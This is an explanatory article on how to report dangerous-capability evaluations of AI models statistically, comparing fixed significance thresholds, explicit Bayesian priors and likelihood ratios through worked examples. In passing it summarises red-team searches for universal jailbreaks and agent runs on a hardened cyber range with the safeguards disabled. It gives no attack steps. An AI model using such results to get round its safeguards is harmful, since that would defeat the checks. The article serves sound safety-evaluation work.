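# Reporting Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: Fixed Thresholds or Explicit Priors

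## What these evaluations report, and two meanings of "threshold"

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI research done without human supervision. AI developers evaluate their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run further tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's procedure, in which the developer picks a suite of tasks that represent some kind of misuse, then tries to make the model score highly on them. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls a capability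 dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

There are three main conventions for stating what a test result shows. In fixed-threshold reporting, evaluators choose a line and a tolerated error rate before the test and report whether the result passes. In explicit-prior reporting, they state their prior beliefs and report how probable the capability is given those beliefs and the data. In likelihood-ratio reporting, they report only how much better one hypothesis predicts the result than another, and readers supply their own prior beliefs. Official guidance does not always cover how to interpret results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from nine countries and the European Union, covers how to run tests in detail but leaves out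 interpretation.

### Three kinds of test

In an automated agent task, the evaluator gives a model a computer, some tools and a goal, then leaves it alone. A recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent starts with network access but no login credentials. Its goal is to take administrative control of the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 12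 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measure what the models can do, which may be more than a member of the public could get from them. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

In a red-team campaign, people or programs act as a model's adversaries, trying one approach after another until they get harmful output or give up. AISI's red-teamers look for, among other things, a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.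 Every system they tested was still open to some form of bypass. Such campaigns often test the model together with its safeguards. According to Shah and colleagues, capability evaluations establish whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming establishes whether those safeguards suffice.

A human uplift trial measures uplift, the gain in people's performance from using an AI system, compared with a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest also had the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI access completed the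 three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer instead, and those with a language model had about four times the control group's odds of answering correctly. The two results are compatible because answering a question about cell culture and keeping cells alive are different abilities, and each trial measured only one of them.

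These results affect a release only once somebody ties them to a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes how its members, who are AI developers, commonly do this. The company names in advance a capability that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, then tests the model for it. The result helps the company decide whether to add safeguards, test further or go ahead. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a level of cyber capability called Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. After preliminary evaluations of its then-unreleased Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. Developers had reasoned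 in the same way about biology in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

The definition of Critical is about how much ability is too much, whereas "cannot rule out" is about how sure the company is, with no figure attached.

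### How able, and how sure

People use "threshold" to mean either a capability threshold or a significance level. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires action. A significance level is the risk, often 5%, that the evaluator accepts of rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true, and it determines how strong the evidence must be to reject it.

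Suppose a policy requires action once an agent succeeds at some attack in 5% of its attempts, and the evaluator works at a 5% significance level. The two figures are unrelated. Choosing the success threshold requires knowledge of attacks and defences, while choosing the significance level requires a view on how bad a mistake would be. A company that raises the success threshold to 10% has decided to tolerate a more capable agent, whereas raising the significance level to 10% means accepting more mistakes about the same agent.

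The significance level and the capability threshold each need their own justification. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes an item on whether evaluators justified their significance level. A capability threshold needs a measurement scale, but NIST, the US standards institute, finds that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, a problem that no choice of statistical convention can fix.

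Explicit-prior reporting depends on a capability threshold, just as fixed-threshold reporting does. In the typical statement, "there is a 4% probability that the agent's success rate is 5% or higher," the capability threshold is 5%, and the 4% is the probability that the agent reaches it. An evaluator could instead publish a whole curve of probabilities and let readers choose their own threshold, but the policy would still have to set one. A likelihood ratio also depends on such a choice, because the evaluator must specify which level of ability counts as the dangerous hypothesis and which as the safe one. Explicit-prior reporting does not need a significance level, however. Advocates of the three conventions can therefore agree entirely on what level of ability is too high, and their dispute is over how to express certainty about whether an agent has reached it.

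### The statistical terms

Hong and colleagues analysed their trial in more than one style, so much of the vocabulary here comes from it. They began with the null hypothesis, the claim that a test sets out to reject, which in their case was that access to language models does not raise the completion rate. They then calculated a p-value of 0.759. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from it as the data observed. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is below the significance level, and theirs was far above it. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, a p-value cannot be the probability that it is true, though people often read it that way.

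They also gave a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates, which ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The procedure that produces such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The data were thus compatible with AI access cutting completions by three quarters or more than doubling them. The interval is wide because the trial had low power, with only nine completions among 153 people. Power is the chance that a test reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true by a stated margin. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, because overlooking a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Current practice falls far short of that standard, and not only in trials with people. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations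 Can and Cannot Prove*, considers two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, has 22.6% power to detect that difference, so it would miss it more than three times in four.

The other family of methods, called Bayesian, starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of that quantity. Combining the two gives the posterior, the distribution after the data. When there are only two hypotheses, the rule is short:

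posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 520 prompts draw no harmful output, and that the model's true harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The probability of this result is about 0.5% if the rate is 1%, and about 7.4% if the rate is 0.5%. The ratio of these likelihoods favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. A reader who began at even odds should now put the probability of the higher rate at about 7%. A reader who began 90% sure of the higher rate should still put it at about 40%.

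A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would solve in an endless series of attempts under the same conditions, could easily differ from 30%. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A Bayesian who starts by treating every rate as equally probable gets a 95% credible interval from about 11% to 61%. Only the Bayesian can claim a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this particular range, and that claim depends on the prior. The label on a range does not always show which kind it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), for example, uses "confidence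 interval" for credible intervals too, for simplicity.

Hong and colleagues also fit a Bayesian model to their trial, and it gave a 77.8% probability that AI access raised completion of the core tasks. The p-value of 0.759 came from the same experiment, but the two analyses differed in much more than their school of statistics. The Bayesian model pooled information from all five tasks, and the researchers added it after the fact because there were so few completions.

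### Presence and absence

One reproducible success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks one. The agent might succeed once in ten thousand attempts, or it might succeed regularly with better elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues add that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. AISI treats even its Zero Energy successes as evidence of the models' minimum capabilities, with no upper limit established, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that it did not get in with those tools and that budget.

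Kaur expresses the asymmetry in likelihood ratios, comparing the hypothesis that some way of eliciting the harmful output exists with the hypothesis that none does. If a test procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced success favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1. A run of failures, however long, barely changes the odds, because the tests would probably have missed a rare ability anyway.

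This holds for whether a model can do something at all, but failures are much more informative about how often it does so. Zero harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts of that kind. Kaur finds cases in which a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm, because the absence of something common is surprising. No amount of testing can therefore show that a model meets a policy forbidding any possibility of a dangerous success, but evaluators can gather evidence on whether it meets a policy that sets a maximum rate.

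### Fifty failures

We can compare the three conventions on the same data using an invented case of the second sort. An agent attempts a dangerous task 50 times, starting fresh each time with no memory of the other attempts, and never succeeds. The developer's policy requires action if the agent's true success rate is 5% or more, and the developer has to tell a regulator, in a sentence or two, what the 50 failures show.

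Such a statement could aim to meet the standard in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), which advises evaluators to provide enough information for results to be understood, trusted and used responsibly. For a reporting convention, "understood" becomes a test of shared interpretation, or whether two competent readers of the same statement reach the same conclusion. "Trusted" becomes a test of auditability, or whether an outsider can check the statement, including what the evaluator chose before the test and what changed after the evaluator saw the data. The third test is whether the statement helps an official decide to release the model, restrict it or wait, given that a missed danger and a needless delay are seldom equally harmful. A convention can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a bare count of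 0 in 50 is about as easy to audit as a result can be, but the official must still work out alone whether the policy requires action.

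## The case for fixed thresholds

Under fixed-threshold reporting, the developer whose agent failed all 50 attempts must tell the regulator that the agent did not pass. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 50 attempts about 7.7% of the time, and the test requires that probability to be no more than 5%. Supporters of the convention would say that the developer ran too few attempts, though the verdict may seem harsh for an agent that never succeeded.

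The central argument for fixed thresholds is that a test's error rate is a property of the procedure and does not depend on what anyone believes about the agents, so it is the same for an optimistic developer and a worried regulator. If a regulator clears only those agents that pass a 5% test, then over many tests at most about one in twenty of the agents at or above the capability threshold will be wrongly cleared. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a talk given at an AI ethics conference, likens auditors of AI systems to "error statisticians", who judge a claim by how well the test could have exposed its faults, rather than to Bayesians, who update a belief. On this view, an audit should above all give critics grounds to challenge a developer's claim and perhaps show that it is false.

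Fixing the thresholds in advance also prevents the developer from choosing them to suit the result. After seeing 50 failures, a developer free to change them could turn the verdict from fail to pass by moving either the capability threshold from 5% to 6% or the significance level from 5% to 10%.

Supporters add that under the convention, two laboratories with the same counts get the same verdict. This is true only if both use the same rule, and NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator, reasoning that no single formula suits every evaluation.

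The guarantee is also narrower than it may sound. Few of the agents over the threshold will pass, but those few could still be most or all of the agents that pass. If developers submitted a hundred agents, each with a success rate of exactly 5%, about five would pass, and the policy would require action on all five.

### The exact test

Let p be the agent's true success rate and p₀ the capability threshold. The null hypothesis is that p is at least p₀, so the evaluator presumes that the agent is dangerous and looks for data that would be surprising if it were. Suppose that the agent makes n independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. The probability of k or fewer successes is then

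P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts succeed. This probability falls as p rises. Of all the rates that the null hypothesis allows, p₀ itself is therefore the one most likely to produce so few successes, and an evaluator who can reject p₀ can reject every higher rate too. Putting p₀ into the formula gives the p-value, and the agent passes if that is no greater than the significance level, α. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, whereas the more familiar bell-curve approximation is unreliable when successes are rare.

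With no successes at all, the sum shrinks to a single term, (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For 50 attempts and a threshold of 5% it is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. One can also run the calculation backwards and find the highest rate that the data fail to reject, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

After 50 clean runs (runs without a success), the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 5.8%, so the developer has not ruled out a rate of 5%. The p-value would still be 5.1% after 58 clean runs and would fall to 4.8% after the 59th.

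The rule of three gives nearly the same answers without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the upper bound after n clean runs is roughly 3/n, or 6% for 50 runs. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that they do so under regulatory requirements. It also warns that the rule can, paradoxically, suggest that an unobserved side effect is more frequent than it really is. The same caution applies to agents, since 5.8% is the highest rate the data allow, not an estimate of the agent's rate. The 3 changes at other significance levels, to about 4.6 at 1% and 5.3 at 0.5%, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a general formula instead.

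Under the rule, lower thresholds also require many more clean runs. A threshold of 1% takes about 300 (Kaur gives the exact figure, 299), and a threshold of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur's worked examples treat 100,000 prompts as the most an evaluator can run. If a harm is so rare that no feasible test could certify its absence, Kaur advises demanding another kind of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

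### How often a safe agent passes

The calculation so far limits the chance that a dangerous agent passes the test, but a safe agent can also fail it by chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 1%, a fifth of the threshold. The chance that it has no successes in 59 runs is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so the test would hold back this acceptable agent about 45% of the time.

The remedy is to run more attempts and tolerate a few successes. Each design below has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true rate is 5%. The last three columns give the test's power, which is its chance of passing agents with lower true rates.

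| Runs | Most successes that still pass | True rate 2% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% | 74% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% | 92% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% | over 99% |

A developer who expects a true rate near 1% and wants a 95% chance of passing therefore needs 181 runs, about three times the minimum. The invented developer's 50 runs are not in the table because no result from 50 runs could have passed. The practical reason to do a power calculation is that it would have shown this before the first run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argued that the literature on language model evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning experiments.

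In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test of this kind and derive its exact power curves. They then applied the method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims made alongside them. This doesn't make the models dangerous, but the tests were too small to support the conclusions attached to them.

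A developer needs far more data to show that a new model is safer than the last one than to show that it falls below a fixed threshold, because chance affects both models' scores in a comparison. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model, and puts the power of eight existing test suites at between 15% and 59%. Those suites may still be large enough to certify one model against a threshold of 1%, which takes 299 prompts if none produces a harmful response.

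### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance may waste many of them, since the answer is often clear before the end. But if an evaluator extends a test after a disappointing result, the guaranteed error rate no longer holds. If a developer plans on 59 clean runs, sees one success and continues to 93 hoping to see no more, the chance of passing an agent with a 5% success rate rises to about 7.5%.

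Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, allows early stopping without this penalty. *Most Powerful Test Sequences with Early Stopping Options* (2021) traces the idea to a two-stage procedure by Dodge and Romig, who saw that stopping based on earlier observations could greatly reduce the number of subjects a study needs. Wald's more general test controls both kinds of error, passing a dangerous agent and failing a safe one.

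For the invented agent, the evaluator would name two success rates, say 5% as dangerous and 1% as safe, and keep a running ratio of the likelihood of the results under the safe rate to their likelihood under the dangerous one. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the agent ever passes is at most one in 20, however long the test continues. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that it ever fails is also at most one in 20.

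An agent that never succeeds passes this test after 73 runs. Each success adds about 39 to the number of runs without a success that the agent needs to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 1% needs roughly 115 runs on average, a little over a third fewer than the 181 in the fixed design of similar power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. These are averages, so a single test may take more runs than the fixed design.

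This is still fixed-threshold reporting. The evaluator calculates a likelihood ratio at every step but uses it only to decide when to stop, and the regulator receives a pass or a fail with stated error rates.

### Who has to prove what

Every test so far has presumed that the agent is dangerous. An evaluator could instead take "the success rate is below 5%" as the null hypothesis and require action only if the data reject it. With 50 runs, rejecting it would take six or more successes. The developer with no successes could release the agent, and so could a developer who had none in five runs or in a single run.

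An evaluator can't reject the null hypothesis without enough data, so the choice of null determines who bears the burden of proof. A null of "capability present" favours caution and gives a developer who wants to release the model a reason to test more. If the null is "no capability" or "no uplift", scarce data favour release, and the same developer has a reason to test less. Both tests can have a 5% significance level, so readers can't tell from the level alone which one the evaluator ran.

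An audit can test in both directions at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) does this for audits in which the auditor picks each new case based on earlier results. It defines a failure mode as a sizeable group of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a target. It then tests two null hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and the "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search strategy will find one within a set budget. Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit. The audit is undecided until one of them is rejected.

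Their method builds on Wald's running ratio and keeps its guarantee whenever the auditor stops. In their experiments it sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the two nulls become exact opposites only if the auditor's strategy can home in on a failure mode whenever there is one. A weak auditor can reject the auditor's null, and so pass the system, simply because it is bad at finding faults. They warn against drawing any general conclusion about a system's robustness from such an audit.

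### Uplift trials

Trials with people usually start from the null hypothesis that the model has no effect, which favours release. Hong and colleagues' trial did this. Small trials seldom reject that null. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public results on whether language models help people with harmful tasks, and six found no significant effect. One of the six had 24 participants, eight in each condition, and another had 30. The developers gave no sample size for four of the nine.

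Vaccaro and colleagues pair their 95% power standard with the usual 5% significance level, and give a fivefold improvement in performance as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. The smallest effect a trial must detect largely determines its size. If 5% of the control group would complete the task, then by the standard approximation a trial needs about 76 people per group to detect a fivefold rise with 95% power, and about 715 per group to detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77 people in their two groups, so their trial was about the right size to detect a fivefold effect but far too small to detect a doubling.

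When a trial finds no significant effect, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. The researchers name in advance the range of effects too small to matter. The null hypothesis of one test is that the true effect lies above that range, and the null hypothesis of the other is that it lies below. If they reject both, they can conclude that the effect is negligible. This puts the burden of proof back on whoever claims safety. Only the upper test matters for release, because an effect below the range would mean that the model makes attackers less effective.

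Hong and colleagues, for example, reported a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of completion rates. If they had named a fivefold improvement as the smallest effect of concern, the whole interval would have been below it, and they could have reported evidence against uplift of that size for novices on those tasks. They could not have done this for a doubling, because the interval extends above 2. The phrase "no significant difference" is true in both cases, so it would have hidden this distinction.

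The advice on significance levels is less settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a level of 0.5% for novel claims about the effects of AI, compared with the 5% that Vaccaro and colleagues use, because the field is young and early false positives would set bad precedents. At 95% power, the stricter level requires about 50% more participants. The guidelines cover trials of AI's effects on human performance in general, including ordinary work, where a false positive may lead a company to buy software that doesn't help. In a trial of biological weapons uplift whose null is "no uplift", a false positive is a false alarm, and a stricter level makes real danger harder to detect, so Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for such trials.

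Both sets of advice also recommend using equivalence tests for null results and deciding before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice. The guidelines also call for a trial's abstract to state whether it was designed to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, which would show readers which side had the burden of proof. They depart from strict fixed-threshold reporting by recommending that researchers treat p-values as a continuous scale of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant" and "non-significant".

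### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one capability. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten of them, and the evaluator tests each separately at the 5% level. The chance of wrongly declaring at least one capability absent is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must meet a level of 0.5%, which raises the minimum number of clean runs per capability from 59 to 104.

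Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a less strict correction, based on the work of the statistician R. J. Simes. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 2α/m, and so on up to α for the largest. Suppose α is 5% and three capabilities have p-values of 2%, 3% and 4%. Under Bonferroni each would have to be below 1.7%, so none passes. Under Simes it is enough that the largest is below 5%. In its basic form, though, the Simes test supports only the conclusion that at least one of the three capabilities is below its threshold, without identifying which.

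If the policy allows release only when the model passes on every capability, the evaluator can test each one at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. A model that is over the threshold on even one capability must still pass the test for that capability, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. The evaluator does need a correction if the developer wants to make separate claims, such as "absent in chemistry", and have all of them hold together.

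When an uplift trial instead starts from a null hypothesis of "no uplift", a correction works against safety, because a stricter significance level requires a larger effect before anyone raises the alarm. Critics have made this complaint about one of OpenAI's biology studies. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want lenient corrections in such trials, with the raw p-values reported alongside the corrected ones.

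### Why 5%?

One objection is that the 5% level is arbitrary. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* traces it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who mainly used 5% and 1% in biology and agronomy and did not intend to set a standard for other sciences. These levels were convenient when computers were scarce and researchers looked up critical values in printed tables. With this cutoff, the invented agent fails after 58 clean runs and passes after 59, though the evidence has hardly changed.

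Defenders of fixed thresholds can accept the criticism of the 5% level and still keep the method. When a group of scientists proposed lowering the standard significance level to 0.5%, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify your alpha* that researchers should instead report and justify every choice they make in designing a study, including the significance level. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of this theory of testing, had already written in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019). In *How to justify your alpha*, Benning (2018) extends the demand to power, the smallest effect of interest and the handling of multiple comparisons, and begins by asking whether the researcher needs a significance level at all.

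One method for choosing the significance level, from Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, is to minimize the average of the two error rates at an effect size that matters. With 50 runs, a dangerous success rate of 5% and a safe one of 1%, the developer has two serious options. If the agent passes only with no successes, the test wrongly passes a dangerous agent 7.7% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 39.5%, an average of about 24%. If one success is also acceptable, those error rates are 27.9% and 8.9%, an average of about 18%. The second test is better if both errors count equally, and its significance level is nearly 28%.

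Few regulators would consider wrongly releasing a dangerous agent and wrongly delaying a safe one equally bad. If wrongful release is twice as bad, the stricter test is better. If it is more than about eight times as bad, the best policy is to withhold the agent regardless of the results of the 50 runs and ask for a larger test. Miller and Ulrich (2019) likewise find in *The quest for an optimal alpha* that the best significance level depends on many features of a research area, though 5% is about right in some realistic cases.

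The significance level should also depend on the number of runs. *Justify Your Alpha*, a later primer on these methods, notes that in a very powerful study a p-value just under 5% can be more probable if the null hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, 38 successes in 1,000 runs are few enough to reject a rate of 5%, but that count is far more probable at 5% than at 1%. A developer with a large budget should therefore accept a stricter level than one with a small budget.

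These methods answer the objection that thresholds are arbitrary, but they weaken the claim that beliefs play no part. Averaging the two error rates with equal weight treats the dangerous and the safe hypothesis as equally probable before the test, and Mudge and colleagues note that one can use other prior probabilities. The finished test's error rates do not depend on anyone's beliefs, but whoever chose its significance level in this way had to judge how probable the danger was and how serious a mistake would be. A regulator could make that judgement once, publish it, and apply the resulting test to every developer.

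## The case for explicit priors

Supporters of explicit-prior reporting want the report to include any judgement of how probable the danger is, so that others can dispute it.

They argue that before allowing a release, an official needs to know how probable it is that this agent's success rate is 5% or more. The exact test's p-value of 7.7% is not that probability. Only a prior can convert one into the other, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that every agent a regulator sees has a true success rate of either 5% (dangerous) or 1% (safe), and passes if it has no successes in 59 runs. The dangerous agents pass about 5% of the time and the safe ones about 55%. If half of all the agents are dangerous, about 8% of those that pass are dangerous, but if nine in ten are, the figure is about 44%. The test is the same in both cases, so the official can't use its significance level to determine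 which case applies.

Supporters add that an official will act on a prior even if the report doesn't state one. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) accept that choosing a prior gives researchers some freedom, but argue that others can criticize the choice once it is stated. They also point out that evaluators usually know something relevant, such as how earlier models from the same developer performed or how hard the task is, and ask why evaluators shouldn't report it.

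Luettgau and colleagues also object to treating a capability threshold as a sharp line. If a policy calls for concern at a score of 25%, few people would regard 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. This is a good argument against comparing a bare score with a threshold, but a confidence interval also addresses the problem. A rule that requires a 95% probability of safety has its own sharp line, between 94.9% and 95.1%.

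### The beta-binomial update

The usual prior for a success rate p is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. To update it, one multiplies the prior by the likelihood of k successes in n independent attempts. Leaving out constants, the calculation is:

prior: p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

likelihood: p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

posterior: p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

The posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The evaluator adds the successes to a and the failures to b. The prior therefore works like a record of a + b earlier attempts. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

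For the invented agent, a developer might start with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every success rate from 0% to 100% equally probable. After 50 failures, the posterior is Beta(1, 51). The probability that the true rate is 5% or more is 0.95⁵¹, or about 7%, so the developer can report a 93% probability that it is below 5%.

Other priors lead to different conclusions. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed it to give the same result whether one measures the success rate or, say, the odds of success. A third evaluator, worried because a similar agent succeeded in about one attempt in eleven, might choose Beta(2, 20), which has a mean of 9%.

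| Prior | Probability of a rate below 5% before the test | The same after 50 failures | Clean runs needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 14% | 98% | 38 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 5% | 93% | 58 |
| Worried, Beta(2, 20) | 28% | 88% | 72 |

If the regulator requires a 95% probability, the agent passes under the Jeffreys prior and fails under the other two.

Of the evaluators, the worried one gives the agent the highest probability of being safe before the test and the lowest after it. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its probability over every success rate up to 100%, and 50 failures in a row almost rule out any rate above 20%. The worried prior concentrates on rates between 5% and 20%, and a rate of 6% would still produce 50 failures in about one test in 22. Readers therefore learn very little from a label such as "worried" or "neutral", so a report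 has to give the distribution itself.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator works out what results to expect under the prior. The uniform prior fails this check for most dangerous tasks. It makes every count from 0 to 50 successes in 50 attempts equally probable, so it implies a 98% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who would not be very surprised by 50 failures does not hold that prior.

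The same arithmetic gives a concrete example of the alleged hidden judgement. The exact test's p-value of 7.7% equals the posterior probability of a success rate of 5% or more under Beta(1, 0), a prior equivalent to one success and no failures. An official who misreads the p-value as the probability of danger has in effect adopted that prior, though nobody chose it. The prior is heavily weighted towards very capable agents, so the misreading is at least cautious here.

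The method extends to graded results, such as "failed", "got into the network" and "took control". *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the beta distribution from two categories to several. The paper's method also lets evaluators use evidence from earlier tests as the prior when they can justify it.

### Pooling across tasks and models

Suppose an evaluator sets an agent 100 different dangerous tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the agent fails all 1,000 attempts. With a separate uniform prior for each task, the evaluator should still expect the agent's success rate to exceed 5% on about 57 of the tasks. If the evaluator assumes a single success rate for all 1,000 attempts, the probability that it exceeds 5% is practically zero. The first analysis ignores what the results on some tasks imply about the others, and the second assumes that all the tasks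 are equally hard.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between analysing each task separately and pooling all the tasks together. Each task has its own success rate, but the evaluator treats these rates as draws from a common distribution and uses the data to estimate how widely they vary. If results are similar across tasks, the estimate for each task moves close to the group average, but if they differ a lot, each estimate stays near that task's own results. Statisticians call this method "partial pooling" and the movement towards the average "shrinkage".

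HiBayES, AISI's framework and software for such models, applies the idea at several levels at once, with repeated attempts inside tasks, tasks inside subject areas, and subject areas inside models. In outline, its simplest version is:

correct answers in area j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The average level μ and the spread σ have their own priors. A computer draws thousands of samples from the joint posterior.

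Luettgau and colleagues tried the framework on public benchmarks of ordinary abilities. In the first trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and they estimated its success rates at 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate of overall ability was midway between the two rates. Averaging the scores for the two areas would give a similar figure, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that this gives no reliable measure of the figure's uncertainty.

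The second trial compared that model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, the hierarchical analysis found much the same differences as conventional tests.

The third example is closer to dangerous-capability work. Four models attempted GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with only about ten attempts per task at each setting. For most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A hierarchical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than a model without separate rates. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary of the work, more reasoning effort improved performance for some of the models.

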